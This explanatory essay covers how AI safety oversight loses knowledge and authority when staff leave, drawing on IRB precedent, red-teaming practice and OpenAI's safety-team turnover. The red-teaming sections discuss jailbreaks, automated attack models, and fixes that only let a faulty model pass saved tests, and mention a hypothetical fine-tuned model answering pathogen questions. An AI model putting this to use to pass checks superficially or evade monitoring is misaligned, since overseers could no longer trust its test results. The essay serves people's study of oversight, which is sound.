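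Many boards do not meet even these requirements. OHRP and FDA list examples of non-compliance, including missing minutes, minutes that do not summarize a disputed issue, and minutes that describe a vote only as "passed unanimously".

Rosenfeld (2020) points out in *Managing What You Can't Measure* that the board members who consider an amendment to a study may not be the ones who considered the original application. They can read all the old documents, which takes a long time, or the minutes, which are typically uninformative. He suspects that boards write the minimum for fear of legal liability. Rosenfeld has designed review software to solve this problem, so he has an interest in describing it as serious, but Stark's observations are consistent with his account. She found that the official record presents the board as a single actor. A newcomer who reads it may not learn which member was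 worried or whose expertise persuaded the others.

The IRB rule would have improved the hypothetical file on the fine-tuning model. The vetting condition was a required change, so the file would have had to include the basis for it, and the successor might have read about the pathogen test. The rule would not have helped with risks that the reviewers considered and accepted. Suppose they had also discussed whether customers could fine-tune the model to write convincing scam messages, and had agreed that existing filters would catch the messages. Because nobody disagreed or asked for a change, the file could leave the discussion out. If those filters changed a year later, the successor could not tell whether her predecessors had relied on them or had never thought about scams.

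### Building a bank of past decisions

Some institutions have tried to record precedents so that they don't depend on members' memories. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes a "decision bank" at Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto, which sorts the ethics board's decisions by issue, such as consent. Only people within the institution can use it. The University of Otago in New Zealand houses a public archive. Stark expects such collections to help boards with high turnover remember what they decided before and to show long-serving members how other people handle similar studies.

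The physician Robert Klitzman went further in 2015 and proposed that IRBs publish their decisions, so that a body of case law could develop. Murphy supports the idea, arguing that it would not add much work because boards already keep minutes and correspondence. A later pilot suggests that Murphy underestimated the work.

The pilot was the work of the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), a group based at the University of Pennsylvania. The team took decisions on comparative effectiveness research, which compares existing treatments with one another, and tried several methods of summarising them for later use. Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, set four criteria for a good method:

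- **Comprehensiveness:** the summary covers what a later board would need to know.
- **Validity:** it represents the decision accurately.
- **Searchability:** a later board can find it when a similar study arrives.
- **Efficiency:** it does not take too much time to produce.

None of the methods met all four, and the team found the task harder than expected. Holly Fernandez Lynch, AEREO's co-chair, concluded that boards would need support to write the summaries as they review each study. A fuller summary takes longer to write, so comprehensiveness conflicts with efficiency. Anyone summarising an old decision also has to work from the existing record, and Seykora and colleagues say that IRB decisions lack robust documentation. If nobody wrote down why the members accepted a risk, a better template will not recover the reason several years later.

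In 2022 Fernandez Lynch said the team was about to test whether boards could write summaries in real time. The team has published no result so far. AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026) still lists the precedent project as in progress in autumn 2026, with research on what helps or hinders it at individual institutions. The group's list of *Publications and Completed Projects* includes the 2021 pilot but no trial of real-time summaries. Writing reasons down at the time is a sensible response to what went wrong in the pilot, but nobody has yet shown that busy boards will do it, or that later members will read what they write.

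A bank of decisions could also preserve mistakes. Joel Seah, an AEREO member working on the follow-up project, told SPIRIT in *Chat-IRB?* that he prefers the term "decision summary" to "precedent" because a board should be free to depart from an earlier decision for good reasons. He recommends regular audits to find old decisions that rested on biased assumptions. Without these audits, a new member might treat a poor decision as settled simply because it is in the database.

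### What carries over to AI review

Stark's account of how boards reason probably applies to AI oversight too. "Reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits" and "safeguards good enough for release" are both too broad to settle a hard case, so a reviewer applying either will naturally look to past decisions.

IRBs have the legal power to block the work they review, which most AI reviewers lack. Even a member who joined last week and knows no earlier cases can vote to refuse a study. A new member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group with a good objection must still persuade the chief executive. The IRB evidence is mostly about lost knowledge in bodies that keep their authority, so it may understate the effect of turnover on AI review, where a departure can take away both knowledge and authority.

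The rules that IRBs apply also change slowly compared with those at AI companies, although American boards face an unsettled period. AEREO expects changes to the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people. *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that the FDA may require a single IRB of record instead of a separate board at each site. That would replace several sets of local precedents with one, and could leave fewer people who remember any given case. Still, an IRB cannot rewrite federal regulations the way an AI company can revise its own safety framework. When a company does revise its framework, a successor has to work out which old decisions still count, which may require knowing the reasons behind them.

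An English research ethics committee that reviews about six studies a month, or around 70 a year, gives a new member the chance to learn its habits by watching a few meetings. An AI safety reviewer has far fewer cases to learn from, and the newest model may be able to do things that no earlier decision considered. Hedrick makes a similar point about data privacy in research, where a decision from a few years ago may not fit current technology. Precedents about AI models are likely to go out of date sooner.

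Having few cases leaves more time to document each one. A board with 70 studies a year may not have time to write a full account of each decision, including the risks it considered and accepted. A company with five major releases a year could ask its reviewers to spend a day on each account, which would take one working week a year.

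## Red teams: what stays when the testers go

When a red team tester leaves, the company keeps her reports and saved tests, but only part of what she knew about finding faults. Much of that skill is tacit, so it is much harder to write down than a reviewer's reasons for accepting a risk, which she can record in a day.

### From brief to report

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a red-teaming exercise with outside experts. OpenAI staff first decide which areas need testing and who should test them. Ideally, each area comes with a starting hypothesis about who might harm whom. Staff then choose which version of the model the testers will get. Testing an early version shows what the model can do before the company adds safeguards, but the findings may be out of date by release.

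Testers receive instructions, an interface and a format for their results. They record each prompt with the model's answer, the type of problem, a risk rating and notes on how they chose the rating. Afterwards, staff compare the findings with company policy and turn some of them into automated tests for later models.

| Step | What the file keeps | What may stay with the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Areas to test, hypotheses, existing safeguards | Doubts about areas the brief leaves out |
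| Testing | Prompts, answers, model version | Hunches, and lines of attack she abandoned |
| Rating | Severity, with notes | A sense of how close a harmless answer came to a harmful one |
| Fixing and retesting | Whether the reported prompt still works | Which fixes were superficial |
| Report and saved tests | Selected findings | Why the team left out the others |

The last column is partly guesswork, since nobody has catalogued what testers fail to write down. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) offers some support. It reports on interviews with 22 practitioners about making and reusing red-teaming datasets. The researchers chose interviews because an observer often cannot see the assumptions behind a dataset.

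Better logging can reduce how much knowledge is lost when a tester leaves. In a January 2026 job advert, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, Claru asks testers to log every test and describes unsuccessful attempts as useful negative evidence. A successor could then see what the previous tester had tried, but might not know whether they gave up on an attack because it was hopeless or because they ran out of time. Teams also discard some successful attacks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends sorting them and turning only a subset into reproducible tests, so some knowledge is lost from the record before anyone leaves.

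Knowledge of which fixes are superficial is probably the most valuable item in the table. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the testers may not know how often it would work, why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. A product team can therefore block the reported prompt without fixing the cause.

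*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) says that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, whereas a small code change often removes an ordinary software bug. It recommends recording such a weakness as a class and listing each instance separately. If the file contains only the instance, a successor who sees that it no longer works may conclude that the whole class has gone. The paper also finds that AI red teams lack the formal procedures that cybersecurity teams have developed over decades, which probably leaves more to the individual tester.

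### Saved tests as memory

A regression test checks whether an old fault has come back. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra in 2026, using jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods, and added new rounds of automated red-teaming. Saved tests remain when testers leave, and they cost little to run. Ahmad and colleagues report that after testers found GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI built tests to detect when the model strayed from its assigned voice. A new employee could run those tests without knowing who found the problem.

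Without such tests, people may assume that a fault has been fixed. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. One interviewee recalled a manager telling testers to skip methods already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those.

Passing a saved test doesn't prove that a fault is gone, though. Suppose the colleague who ran the fine-tuning test at the hypothetical company now leaves too. He saved 60 questions about pathogens that the fine-tuned model had answered. His successors repeat the fine-tuning on the newest model, ask the 60 questions and get 60 refusals. The fault may be gone, but the developers may instead have trained the model on questions so similar that it refuses these and little else, or a new filter may be blocking them before they reach the model. The colleague had once seen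 a fix fail when he reworded the questions, but he never wrote that down because the company replaced the fix a week later.

The result should reassure the team less if a model that still had the fault could easily pass. Suppose the team initially puts the chance that the fault is gone at 50%, and assumes that a model without the fault would certainly pass. If a faulty model would pass 80% of the time because its developers had worked from these questions, a pass raises the chance that the fault is gone only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 56%. If the team writes new questions that a faulty model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance to 91%. The departed tester could have told the team which case was closer to the truth.

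*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) updated a public test set of harmful requests from 2024 and ran the old and new versions on 14 models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on the update, but only because a filter blocked every request before it reached them. Their scores therefore don't measure how the models themselves would have answered.

The same comparison suggests how test sets age. On English requests, the average score was 0.06 lower on the new set than on the old one. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49, and Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, dropping from fourth place to ninth. The old requests had therefore made some models look much safer relative to their rivals. Ageing may not explain the whole drop, since half the new requests included a jailbreak technique and the new set covers 21 more kinds of risk.

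Products change as well as models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence may weaken after a model update or when new documents enter the system, and lists safety regression testing among the open problems. In April 2025, Microsoft's red team published a list of ways AI agents fail. A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories and reported that experience had proved some of the original predictions false. A company that had built its tests from the first list could have passed them all without checking any of the seven new categories. Counting the tests would not have revealed the gap, because, according to *RACC* (2026), fixed test sets provide no principled measure of how thoroughly they cover a model's safety behaviour.

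Companies therefore have to retire old tests, which gives staff another thing to remember. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says OpenAI introduced harder tests because its earlier ones had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored too well for the tests to show much progress. It warns against comparing scores across system cards because policies, graders and data change. It also says that OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests and renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the underlying test. Without that note, a newcomer might think the company had dropped a test for violence.

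### Who does the testing

A permanent internal team has the best chance of recognising an old fault in a new product. Microsoft officially set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe repeated rounds of testing and fixing on the company's Phi-3 models. A tester who stays for the second round can see whether the first fix removed a problem or only moved it elsewhere. The team has also put some of its know-how into PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that new members can use from their first day to run and score attacks. But a permanent team can become too familiar with a product, and it cannot employ a specialist in everything.

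Outside experts hired for one launch offer much more variety. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They worked in four phases from March to June, with only ten people in the first. These testers are expected to leave when the work ends, and the company loses anything they have not written down unless it calls them back. They also may not be free to publish a fuller account later. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisations encourage or even require red teamers to keep the vulnerabilities they find confidential.

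A standing outside network, such as the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, falls between the two. The company calls on members for particular projects, so someone who tested the last model may return for the next one and ask what happened to her findings. The network preserves more memory if the same people come back often and someone at the company remembers who found what. Embedded assessors see more of the company's internal systems, but their stays have been short.

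Since 2026, software has also held some of the testers' skill. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find faults in other models, because exercises with human testers take too long to design and run at the scale it needs. In a trial of one kind of attack against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. GPT-Red invents new attacks instead of repeating saved ones, and OpenAI keeps it when testers leave. For this kind of attack, at least, losing a tester should now weaken OpenAI's red-teaming less than it would have two years ago.

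The company also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The family's strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts in one category. That is a large improvement, but GPT-Red can now find few weaknesses there, and a different attacker might find more. OpenAI still uses human and outside testers alongside it. Bullwinkel and colleagues argued in early 2025 that people were needed to decide which risks matter, define new kinds of harm and judge answers in specialist fields such as medicine. A company that relied on GPT-Red alone would still need someone to decide what it should look for.

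### Why testers leave

More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and nobody had more than about four years. The youth of the field may explain this more than turnover does. But some of the staffing was plainly temporary, such as one team made up entirely of four part-time interns. They could all leave at the end of a university term, taking everything the team had learned with them.

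The work can also be distressing, since testers have to draw out violent, sexual or hateful material and then study it. Most of the interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman said that men on her team who were uncomfortable with AI-generated pornography moved to other tasks or left, and that managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Testers also described pressure from superiors to be lenient with the product. In one project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side.

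Ren and colleagues recruited their interviewees through social media and personal contacts. All were in China, so conditions at the largest American developers may differ. Red teamers outside China have also reported distress. Pendse and colleagues cite earlier research and press accounts in which red teamers described nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They also mention an Anthropic study whose participants felt positively about the work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects. This evidence gives good reasons why a tester might leave, but it doesn't reliably show how many do.

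Insecure contracts are another likely cause. Pendse and colleagues say that many red teamers are not full-time employees, and the Claru job is part-time and paid by the hour. There is more research on data workers, who label and check the material used to train AI. A report published by the American union CWA, based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, says they are employed through complex networks of contractors. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, companies in China want to keep experienced data workers because replacements need training and take time to become efficient, yet many leave because the pay is poor. Red teamers with rare expertise may have better terms, so these findings apply most readily to contractors who do routine testing.

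### Measuring the cost of a departure

No published study appears to have measured whether a red team finds fewer faults after testers leave. A company could not find out by counting the faults its own team reports, because a drop could mean that the team has lost its best tester or that it is testing a safer model.

An experiment could avoid this problem by planting known faults in copies of a model. Each team would first test several versions together. Researchers would then randomly assign teams to keep all their members, exchange half of them for equally qualified newcomers, or make the same exchange after a thorough handover. Every team would then test the same new version, which would contain both new planted faults and old ones hidden by superficial fixes that let the model pass every saved test. If the teams with newcomers did worse only on the old faults, they had probably lost knowledge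 from the earlier testing. If they did worse on the new ones too, the exchange had probably disrupted how they worked together.

Suppose stable teams find 60% of the faults and disrupted teams find 50%. An experiment would need about 385 chances to find a fault in each group, or roughly 20 teams facing 20 faults each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The real number would be higher because a strong team tends to do well on all its faults. A company with a large internal team could run a cheaper version whenever a product comes back for retesting, by randomly choosing whether the new group of testers includes someone who tested it last time.

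## Why authority leaves with the person who held it

Even if the reviewer in the hypothetical case had written everything down before she left, her successor would still have to persuade the product team to keep the vetting condition. The former reviewer could do that partly because people at the company trusted her, and written records would not transfer that trust to her successor.

### How a reviewer without a veto gets her way

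When the reviewer started, nobody had to consult her. In her first months she found a fault in a new product and helped the engineers fix it in an afternoon, so the launch went ahead on time. The product manager began asking her opinion and later invited her to planning meetings.

Early access changed what she could ask for. Six months before a launch, a team can restrict fine-tuning by adjusting the design, but a week before, the same request means a delay that somebody has to explain to the chief executive. After one such dispute, a vice-president took her side and let others know he would do so again. She seldom had to appeal to him after that, because product managers expected to lose.

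Suppose a reviewer has influence because she is invited to planning meetings, a vice-president backs her in disputes, and product managers have seen her help. No rule gave her any of this. When she leaves, nobody invites her successor to the meetings, and the successor hears about launches when they are already hard to change. If the vice-president moves instead, the reviewer is still invited but has nobody to back her in a dispute. A new product manager may never have seen her help with anything and may regard her only as a source of delay.

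This kind of influence is easier to lose than knowledge. The reason for the vetting condition is lost only when everyone who knows it has left. The reviewer's arrangement works only while she, the vice-president and the product manager all stay in their jobs. Suppose each of the three has a 20% chance of leaving or moving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all three remain after t years is (0.8ᵗ)³, which falls much faster than the chance that at least one remains.

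| Years | At least one of the three remains | All three remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 95% | 26% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% |

The last column overstates the problem, because people can form new relationships. If a good working relationship lasts 18 months on average and takes six months to replace, a reviewer has one three quarters of the time. A reviewer who needs two, with a sponsor and a product manager, would have both about 56% of the time. But if managers change every few months, the reviewer may never have time to earn their trust.

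### What people in these jobs describe

The best evidence on informal authority comes from interviews with technology workers whose job was to make AI products fairer or less harmful. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people. Of these, 21 were mainly current or former ethics workers, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. Most of the ethics workers could not order a change before a launch and relied instead on personal relationships, allies in middle management and tact.

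One of them, Dave, tried to find out who had the most influence in a product team before presenting his results, so that the right people would be in the room. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Dave's successor would have to work out again who had influence in each team, and would probably not find the answer in his reports.

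Ali and colleagues identify three barriers to ethics work. Companies put product launches first, so teams resisted advice that might delay one. Companies also rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets, and the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure. The third barrier was frequent reorganisation, which several interviewees mentioned. The main account of its effects comes from James, a doctoral student whose team had three different bosses during his three-month internship. He had no access to earlier knowledge that might have helped him avoid projects the company had already tried.

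The researchers infer from this that reorganisations could also break up relationships that ethics workers had taken time to build. The inference is plausible, but one intern's story is weak evidence for it, especially since an intern has little time to build relationships.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk, or those who agreed may have been the most frustrated.

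*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), a study based on interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies, found the same dependence on personal relationships. Sixteen of them discussed the importance of building relationships with product teams. One described a team that had its own engineers and designers but no product, so its members had to find product teams willing to work with them. A researcher on another new team said they relied on "folk knowledge" to learn which systems they could audit.

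The product staff who cooperated were often people with a personal interest in ethics or fairness. If one of them changes jobs, the ethics team may lose access to that product even if its own members all stay. Five of the 26 interviewees were contractors or volunteers, so some of this work may have no permanent post for a successor to fill.

Ethics workers knew that this was fragile and tried to turn their work into routines. Ahlawat and colleagues describe fixed release procedures, documentation requirements and testing tools built into systems that many teams use. A successor can inherit all of these. But the arguments that persuaded product teams were mostly about complying with regulation or improving the product, and other concerns made less headway. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics". If that is right, a departing reviewer leaves behind routines for the concerns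 that product teams accepted most easily. Her more unusual objections depended on her own standing, so the company is likely to stop hearing them once she has gone.

Neither study followed a team through a change of staff, so neither measured how much less influence a successor had. Both also describe conditions in 2022 and 2023, before today's more formal reviews of the most capable models. A new member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives the reports on a model regardless of their standing with colleagues. Personal standing probably matters most for things the rules don't cover, such as how early staff mention a problem and how seriously executives take a warning.

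Even good relationships covered only part of a company, and a reviewer's departure takes away influence only where she had some. Some of the ethics workers who spoke to Ali and colleagues stopped engaging with product teams that showed no interest. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

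### Exit, voice and the people who stay

A departure can also change how the remaining staff behave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though it faced competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain.

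Safety staff who care most about standards may be the first to leave, particularly if they can easily find work elsewhere. If three people on a team of ten raise most of the objections and then leave, the team loses 30% of its staff and perhaps nearly all of its objections. The other seven may agree with them but dislike arguing, or may have supported an objection only after someone else raised it.

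The people who stay may also become more cautious. If they see a colleague object and then lose her job, they may keep their doubts to themselves. A company can hire replacements for the outspoken people who left, but the newcomers will say little if they believe speaking up is dangerous.

Hirschman also saw that the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. A manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who could join a rival. Once she leaves, she loses that leverage and has to apply pressure from outside.

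Former staff sometimes influence a company effectively from outside. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that former OpenAI employees and independent experts sent a letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control, and said it had made the decision after discussions with both attorneys general. The letter was one of several pressures on the company, so its effect is hard to judge.

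Outside pressure works better on slow, public changes than on quick, private ones. An attorney general can act on a change of corporate structure, which is public and takes months, but a company may drop a vetting condition in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing. A former employee's knowledge of the company's models also goes out of date quickly. A member who resigns in protest from an outside advisory board likewise gives up access in order to apply pressure from outside, though she usually had less access to lose.

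### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

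*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the first press report, which was that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said publicly that they had mishandled sensitive information. In a further statement on 9 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

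OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company gave no specific reasons for the dismissals and did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers gave their side in an 8 October letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking information to a news site that had reported on a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor.

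Each of the three describes a different situation:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says the investigation had no precedent, that the company was still developing its policies as the work went on, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad behaviour. The letter says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
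- **Wang** says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that the IT department had not removed it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a further detail that emerged later in October. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Someone might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or might use them with everyone, so the setting alone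 does not show what the researchers sent.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have had a clear general rule on sensitive information while nobody had settled how it applied to an unprecedented investigation with an outside evaluator. The dispute would then be about who had authorised what. Balesni's account illustrates how weak informal authority can be. By his telling, senior people knew about and supported his work, but he still lost his job. A written mandate stating what he could share and with whom would have protected him better and made any breach easier for OpenAI to prove.

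Much of this has not been established. At the end of October, members of Congress were still asking OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Knowing whether other staff did similar things and kept their jobs would also help clarify the motive. Wang's case may have little to do with the other two, because the reason she gives for her dismissal concerns an executive's email and has no obvious link to METR.

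In their letter, Korbak and colleagues worry mainly about the people who stayed. They say that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They knew those colleagues well, but they also had a grievance, and nobody has published a measure of how willing OpenAI's staff were to raise concerns before and after the dismissals. Staff had spoken up before; according to the letter, 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A fall in the number willing to sign something similar would be better evidence of a chilling effect than anything now public.

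The fear is reasonable even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot tell which conduct is safe, and may avoid even an authorised call to METR. The company may have legal reasons not to discuss individual cases, but it could still publish clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, as the letter asked.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far, and in November the company named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Whoever replaced Korbak as METR's contact would still have had to rebuild METR's trust, and would have had good reason to be more guarded.

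On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar responded to the dismissals by sending OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asking its chief executive to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, their letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the two employees knew about the problem and raised it, but lacked the authority to change the decision.

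### What a leaver may still say

A former employee's knowledge stays useful only if she can share it. A confidentiality agreement stops her from revealing what she learned at work. A non-disparagement agreement can go further and stop her from criticising the company even when she relies only on public facts.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. After the report, the company dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Former staff could then speak more freely, but they still had to keep company information confidential. The hypothetical reviewer could say publicly that dropping the vetting condition was a mistake, but her audience would have to take her word for it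 because she could not describe the pathogen test.

Whistleblower laws can override such agreements in some cases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at frontier AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. The law does not protect reports to journalists or private evaluators such as METR. Whether a dropped vetting condition would be serious enough to qualify is debatable.

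A lack of protection can also cause turnover. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at one company, told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to have to act as a whistleblower if a problem surfaced near a launch, and saw nothing in place to protect him.

The reviewer's successor most needs her knowledge, and no law has to change for the two of them to talk. If she left on good terms, the company could allow a ten-minute phone call about the vetting condition. If security escorted her out for a breach of trust, her successor might decide that calling her was too risky.

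## Safety teams at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The October 2026 dismissals came after more than two years in which OpenAI had broken up, merged or reorganised most of the teams that worked on the safety of its models. OpenAI is the best-documented case, partly because so many former staff have publicly explained why they left. The record shows more clearly who left than what happened to their work. Members of a disbanded team may continue the same tasks elsewhere in the company, and a team may keep its name after it has stopped doing its original job.

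### Where the work went

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over as alignment lead but moved to Anthropic that August, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. By July 2026, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research, was head of alignment. Alignment research therefore continued, but under at least three leaders in just over two years.

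The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a later team, Mission Alignment, as the successor to Superalignment, but the two had different jobs. OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, whose author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic. The company disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", then announced in July that he was leaving. If nobody has taken over that title, OpenAI may have lost a senior internal advocate for its mission, but technical research was never his team's main job.

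The AGI Readiness team at OpenAI advised on whether the company and society were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, saying that no leading developer was ready for AGI. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the company gave part of the team's work to its chief economist and absorbed the rest into other teams. An economist can study AI's effect on jobs, and a policy team can study regulation, but neither has an obvious duty to assess whether the whole company is ready.

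Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left soon after he did. In a message quoted in TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she gave his departure and the end of the team as reasons, and mentioned "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". Her account fits the contagion that Hancock and colleagues suspected in their turnover data.

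The senior safety posts have changed hands often too.

| Post at OpenAI | Holder | Time in post | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment lead | Jan Leike | Until May 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| Alignment lead | John Schulman | May to August 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | Moved to work on AI reasoning |
| Head of Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to spring 2025 | Moved to healthcare uses of AI |
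| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until late 2024 | Joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Late 2024 to July 2026 | Left the company |
| Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain | Since July 2026, at first as interim head | Still in post in autumn 2026 |
| Chair, Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal | From early 2025, for a one-year term | Left the company in July 2026 |

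Neither Mądry nor Candela lasted a year as head of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI did not announce either change when it happened. Both stayed at the company, so their successors could still ask them questions. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had worked closely on the next version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably remain involved in some way. The effect of the moves on the authority of safety staff is less clear. An anonymous former senior employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, safety staff lost authority when OpenAI moved him, even though he stayed at the company.

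The largest reorganisation came in July 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Glaese, whose job grew to cover both research and safety. Heidecke left, and Jain replaced him, reporting to Glaese. In a memo that Zeff reported in WIRED, Chen told staff that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to have an earlier, more direct say in decisions about models and launches.

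Chen's argument has some force, since early access made the hypothetical reviewer's requests easy to grant. Critics quoted by The Next Web reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both effects could be real. Safety staff may hear about a new model months earlier, but the executive who settles their disputes with researchers is now also responsible for the research. It would be easier for her to act on an early warning, but acting on a late one might conflict with her own team's deadline.

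### Promises that outlived their teams

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it then had to superalignment, a problem it hoped to solve within four years (Fortune, 2024). Researchers need computing power because they cannot test ideas about advanced models without running them. Fortune later reported that the Superalignment team never received what OpenAI had promised. When Leike left, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". After OpenAI dissolved the team, no group was responsible for requesting the rest of the promised computing power.

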